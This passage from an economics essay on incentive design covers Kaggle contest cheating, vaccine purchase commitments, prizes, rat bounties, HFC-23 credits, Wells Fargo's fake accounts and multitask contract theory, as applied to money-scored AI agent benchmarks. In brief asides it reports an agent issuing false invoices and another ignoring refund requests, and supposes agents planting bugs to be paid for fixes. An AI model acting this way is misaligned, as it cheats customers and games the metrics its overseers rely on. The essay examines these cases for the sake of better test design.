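Hiding the answers protects a contest only if entrants can't find them elsewhere. In 2019, the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to predict how quickly animals would find homes. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the winning team, BestPetting, had obtained the answers, probably by copying them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle.

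The team hid coded answers in its program under dull names such as "process" and used them for only one pet in ten to make the results look realistic. It won $10,000 with a score that Vice gives as 0.912 out of 1. Without the answers it would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because perfect answers for a tenth of the pets should raise a score of 0.43 to only about 0.48. The cheating itself isn't in doubt. A member of the team apologised, and Kaggle banned him permanently.

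The contest's judges didn't catch the fraud. Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, discovered it nine months later while helping PetFinder.my put the winning program to use. He thinks Kaggle should require all winners to publish their code. That would have let the other contestants look for the trick immediately, though they might still have missed it because it was disguised.

SWE-Lancer's public answers are a similar weakness, except that an AI model could benefit from them without anybody intending to cheat.

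### Paying for each dose of vaccine

Netflix paid $1 million for a program it didn't use. A sponsor can avoid this by pledging to pay for each unit that people use, which economists call an advance market commitment. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion pledge of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

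Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the terms. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each one also received part of the $1.5 billion, as an extra payment on its first doses, in proportion to how much it promised to supply:

**share of the fund = doses promised per year ÷ 200 million**

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If the fund had instead added a fixed amount to the price of each dose, without linking the money to capacity, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, though more slowly.

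The countries that received the vaccine paid part of the price, a market test that the Netflix Prize lacked. Kremer and colleagues consider this test useful for products that are far from completion, because it stops donors from wasting money on something that meets the technical specification but that nobody wants.

By 2016, manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year to 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives. It is much less clear how many of those lives were saved by the commitment. The vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so it contributed little to their invention, and nobody knows how quickly poor countries would have got them without it.

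The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries introduced at around the same time without an advance commitment. In poor countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two vaccines, and shortages or local demand could explain part of the gap. Kremer and colleagues also helped design the programme, so they aren't neutral judges of it. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of their paper, calls for further checks on the estimates.

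Activists have objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer enough to persuade companies to take part, and that a low price might have led richer countries to demand discounts too. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. But both companies later continued to supply doses at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less from the start.

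Paying for use doesn't prevent every kind of gaming, since people can also inflate a count, as officials who paid for rat tails discovered.

### When prizes work

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), Brian Wright compares prizes with the two main alternatives, patents and research contracts, and shows that the best choice depends on what the sponsor and the inventors each know. A patent lets inventors use their own knowledge of what an invention is worth, but also lets them charge monopoly prices. A prize avoids the monopoly, but the sponsor must decide how much the invention is worth, and several teams may duplicate each other's work. If the sponsor already knows who should do the research and how, a contract can avoid that duplication.

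In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the size of a reward. The government would auction a patent, use the bids to estimate its value, and usually buy it and let everyone use the invention. Occasionally, at random, it would sell the patent to the highest bidder instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid honestly. The right design for a reward also depends on how close the product is to completion, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find for payments per dose in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*.

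The historical evidence on prizes is mixed. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied a century of awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted more entrants and seem to have improved the quality of patents in the fields they covered, and medals mattered more than money. This fits the X Prize, whose winner spent three times the prize money.

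A study of the Royal Society of Arts is much less encouraging about prizes. For a long time, the society refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so people with valuable ideas tended to patent them instead. It eventually called its efforts "futile" and began campaigning for stronger patents, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *18th century prizes really stimulate innovation* (2017).

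The longitude reward let inventors keep their patents, which may be one reason it did better. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) argues that the prize attracted important inventors, progress payments helped them fund their research, and patents encouraged them to disclose their methods. According to *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022), the reward is widely misunderstood, and prizes are best at promoting refinements. The Netflix Prize fits that description, since every team was improving the same kind of prediction.

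*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray et al., 2012) followed a $10 million X Prize for fuel-efficient cars and found that writing the conditions and running the contest were much harder than economic theory assumes. The Board of Longitude had similar difficulties.

### Which AI tests follow these rules

The prizes and the vaccine programme suggest that test designers should repeat the trial, hide the answers, use independent judges, disclose the winning method and pay only for what people use. Each of the tests scored in money follows some of these rules.

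| Rule | AI tests that follow it | AI tests that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat trials | Vending-Bench 2 (about five runs per model), MMM-Bench (five businesses per model) | Suleyman's test (one success is enough), Bottleneck's second trial (one run per model) |
| Hidden answers | Remote Labor Index (230 of its 240 projects are private) | SWE-Lancer (the finished repairs are public) |
| Independent judges | Remote Labor Index (its organisers didn't develop the models) | SWE-Lancer (OpenAI tests its own models) |
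| Disclosure | MMM-Bench, in part (it lists the result of every business) | Vending-Bench 2 (its leaderboard gives only averages) |
| Payment on use | Andon's San Francisco store, MMM-Bench | GDPval, Remote Labor Index, Vending-Bench 2 |

GDPval is a borderline case for independent judges, since OpenAI recruited the graders but they preferred a competitor's model at launch.

A test in a real market is harder to repeat than one in a simulation, but nobody has to keep the answers secret, because no model can have memorised what customers will buy next month.

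AI developers can copy a model exactly, so they don't face the question Harrison did of whether another craftsman could make a second timekeeper. But outsiders still can't check a result if the developer withdraws the model or keeps its instructions secret. Useful disclosure for an AI agent would include the exact version of the model, its prompt and tools, every human intervention, and the records of all its runs, including the failures.

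## Rat tails, HFC-23 credits and bank accounts: payments for a count that were gamed

The vaccine donors paid for doses that poor countries had also agreed to help pay for, and those doses are hard to fake. Other organisations have paid for things that people could produce without achieving the payer's goal. French officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails, carbon markets paid factories to destroy a waste gas, and the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded employees for opening accounts. In each case, people made money by raising the count without serving the goal, as Goodhart's law would predict.

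### Rat tails in Hanoi

In the 1890s, the French built modern sewers under their part of Hanoi, and brown rats soon moved in. By 1902, researchers knew that rat fleas spread plague, and officials feared the disease would arrive from southern China. Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so that April officials offered the public a bounty. The historian Michael Vann pieced the story together from colonial archives and describes it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.

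Officials paid hunters about a penny a tail. They asked only for the tails because they didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann explains in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018). The scheme looked like a great success at first, because the number of rats reported killed rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000.

After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they could breed. Investigators also found rat farms in nearby villages and a network that smuggled rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

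Hunters were paid by the tail, so they could earn more by cutting off a female rat's tail and releasing her than by killing her. They earned one penny for her tail either way, but if she lived and had eight young, they could earn another eight pennies. Smuggling may have been the most dangerous response, since any live rats from elsewhere could have brought plague into the city the officials were trying to protect.

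Nobody knows how many of the tails came from farms or smugglers, so it isn't clear whether the bounty increased or reduced the number of rats in Hanoi. The French eventually decided it was more effective to quarantine the sick, burn their belongings and often their homes, and seize corpses. These measures angered local people.

Paying only for whole dead rats would have stopped people from releasing live rats, but not from farming them. The officials needed a check that didn't depend on what people brought in, such as the number of rats inspectors could trap in randomly chosen sewers.

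An AI agent can also produce the counted item without the result it is supposed to indicate. For example, each of Saul's 50 paid testers would have counted as a GutCheck user.

There is only poor evidence for a similar story that economists often tell, in which people in colonial Delhi bred cobras for a bounty. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour to an 1873 newspaper report about Madras that mentioned breeding only as an allegation. In 1887, the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that snake breeding for rewards was "highly improbable".

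### Making more gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a United Nations climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, and allowed its buyer to emit that much more.

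Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits from projects in developing countries peaked above €24 in 2008, as Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports. For one tonne of HFC-23, this gives:

**income from credits = 12,000 × €24 = €288,000**

**cost of destruction < 12,000 × €1 = €12,000**

A factory selling at the peak would therefore have made at least €276,000 per tonne, and even at €2 a credit it would have made €12,000. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), the credits for some waste gases could be worth more than the cost of producing the main product. A factory in that position could profit from making refrigerant even if it sold none of it.

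Making extra gas and then destroying it may sound harmless, but the credits allow someone else to pollute. Suppose a factory normally releases 10 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. If it destroys them instead, it prevents the equivalent of 120,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns 120,000 credits, so total emissions stay the same after the buyers use them. If it raises its output of the gas to 30 tonnes and destroys all of it, it earns 360,000 credits for the same real reduction:

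**extra emissions = 360,000 − 120,000 = 240,000 tonnes**

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another very potent greenhouse gas. The projects were part of Joint Implementation, the part of the Kyoto system for industrialised countries. The Adam Smith Institute's *Why the answer is a carbon tax and not carbon credits* quotes the paper's finding that every project raised its waste gas to "unprecedented levels" once extra gas could earn extra credits.

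The plants included KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and one run by HaloPolymer. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that their waste gas increased sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Three projects removed safeguards from their documentation in 2011 and increased their gas production, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

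Physics Today notes that at least two plants made more waste gas without a corresponding rise in their main product, so higher sales of that product don't fully explain the increase at those plants. But Kollmuss says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers can't prove fraud and can only point to the facts.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study of the Clean Development Mechanism, similarly found that HCFC-22 plants in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it.

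The effect on the climate is less certain there. The mechanism issued over 540 million credits, about a third of its total, to 19 HFC-23 projects. A study described by Carbon Pulse found that some factories received too many credits after increasing production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, while others received too few. These errors may have cancelled out, leaving the total number of credits roughly right, but factories would still have had a reason to produce more gas.

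Weak oversight made gaming easier in Joint Implementation. National governments regulated 97% of its projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*, and a government has little reason to reject credits that its own companies can sell abroad. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimates that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional reductions, and recommends international oversight.

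The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013, two years before the Russian study came out. A ban removes the reason to make extra gas, but it also removes the payment for destroying the gas that factories would produce anyway. Paying only slightly more than the cost of destruction would have kept most of the benefit and left little profit in making extra gas.

An AI agent that earned money for every bug it fixed could create its own work in the same way, by adding bugs to the software first. SWE-Lancer rules this out because its list of past jobs doesn't change. A company that paid an agent for each repair to its current software wouldn't have this protection unless it checked who introduced each bug.

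### Two million accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo wanted its existing customers to buy more of its products, supposedly because they were satisfied with its service. It set sales targets and paid employees for meeting them. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, thousands of employees responded by signing customers up for products without their knowledge or consent. This had gone on for at least five years when the regulator acted in September 2016.

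A Wells Fargo employee could open a deposit account in a customer's name and briefly move money into it from the customer's existing account. The regulator called this "simulated funding" in its order, according to the law firm Goodwin (2016). Employees opened roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised, according to BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo sales incentives lead to $185M in CMPs*. Some customers paid overdraft fees because their money was in the wrong account, or annual fees for cards they had not requested.

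The CFPB (2016) cites the bank's own analysis for the estimate of more than two million accounts, so the bank had the records it needed to discover the problem. The regulator found that the bank had not monitored its incentive programmes carefully enough.

Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the CFPB, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to another federal regulator. It fired 5,300 employees, according to NAFCU's *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016). It also had to refund customers an expected $2.5 million and hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices, as Banking and Finance Law Daily (2016) reports.

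The penalties come to about $90 per suspect account, but the refunds to only about $1.20. Most of the accounts probably cost the customer little or nothing, which would have made them easy to overlook, but they could still earn an employee a bonus. Wells Fargo could have made faking much harder by rewarding employees only for accounts that customers were still using several months later.

Among the AI agents, Quinn came closest to what the bank's employees did when it issued false invoices. Quinn still needed its victims to pay, whereas the employees could move customers' money themselves. An agent with access to customers' stored card details could also take the money itself, so a false sale could bring in real revenue before anyone noticed.

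### Why weak incentives can be best

Strong incentives can do damage even when nobody cheats, because people neglect work that isn't counted. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. They may work harder on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the worker's other tasks. If another important task is hard to measure and competes for the worker's time, the bonus should be smaller. Sometimes the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

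Suppose a teacher willingly spends four hours a week on tested skills and four on other skills for a fixed wage. Each hour on tested skills raises the class's score by one point. The school offers a bonus of *b* dollars per point, and the teacher responds like this:

**tested hours = 4 + 0.4 × *b***

**other hours = 4 − 0.2 × *b***

The school values the week's teaching at $20 × tested hours × other hours, so either kind of teaching is useless without the other.

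| Bonus per point | Tested hours | Other hours | Value of teaching | Value less bonus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $320 | $320 |
| $3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | $354 | $338 |
| $10 | 8 | 2 | $320 | $240 |
| $20 | 12 | 0 | $0 | −$240 |

The test score and the teacher's total hours rise with every increase in the bonus, but the school does best with a bonus of $3. At $10, the score is twice as high as it was with no bonus, but the school has paid $80 for teaching that is worth no more. If the school looked only at scores, it would choose the $20 bonus.

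Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which a builder can switch effort freely between finishing on time and paying attention to detail. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, a fixed wage is best.

They add in a footnote that the same approach works when people can manipulate the measure. If manipulation wastes resources, the best bonus balances the real work it encourages against the manipulation it encourages. This fits the HFC-23 credits, which paid up to 24 times the cost of destroying the gas.

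### From employees to trained models

The argument for weak incentives depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If preparing for the test made it easier to teach the other skills, a larger bonus could improve both. The argument also requires that the worker be willing to do some useful work without a bonus. The model assumes that pay rises linearly with the measured result and that workers are risk-averse, although the result for the builder holds without risk aversion.

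Competition for attention partly carries over to an AI model told to maximise one number. A model doesn't get tired, but its tokens and time are limited. Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests in Vending-Bench partly to save tokens. More tokens could reduce this problem, but refunds would still cost the agent money.

It is less safe to assume that an AI model will keep doing useful work that nobody counts than to assume that a teacher will. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus changes what a teacher gains from each hour but not what the teacher enjoys or cares about. Training can change an AI model's tendencies themselves. An AI model that pays refunds because of its earlier training might stop if developers then train it only to increase a bank balance.

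The straight-line assumption fits an open-ended score reasonably well, but not a fixed target, which gives no credit for a near miss. An AI agent also isn't necessarily averse to risk, since one that maximises its average balance would accept any gamble with a positive expected profit.

Weakening the incentive is also hard with such an agent. A school can cut a bonus from $10 to $3, but dividing every score by ten doesn't change which action is best for an agent that cares only about its balance. The testers have to give it something to weigh against the money, such as a penalty for each unpaid refund. They could also stop counting profit above a certain amount, so that an agent that reached the limit would gain nothing from further cheating.

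Some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies transfer more easily. They point out that employers can restrict what workers do when performance is hard to measure, much as Andon Labs banned cold outreach in MMM-Bench. They also recommend putting the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another. A shop could score one agent on its purchase prices and have another agent with no profit target handle refunds. The refund agent would need its own access to the shop's money, or the first agent could improve its results by refusing to pay.
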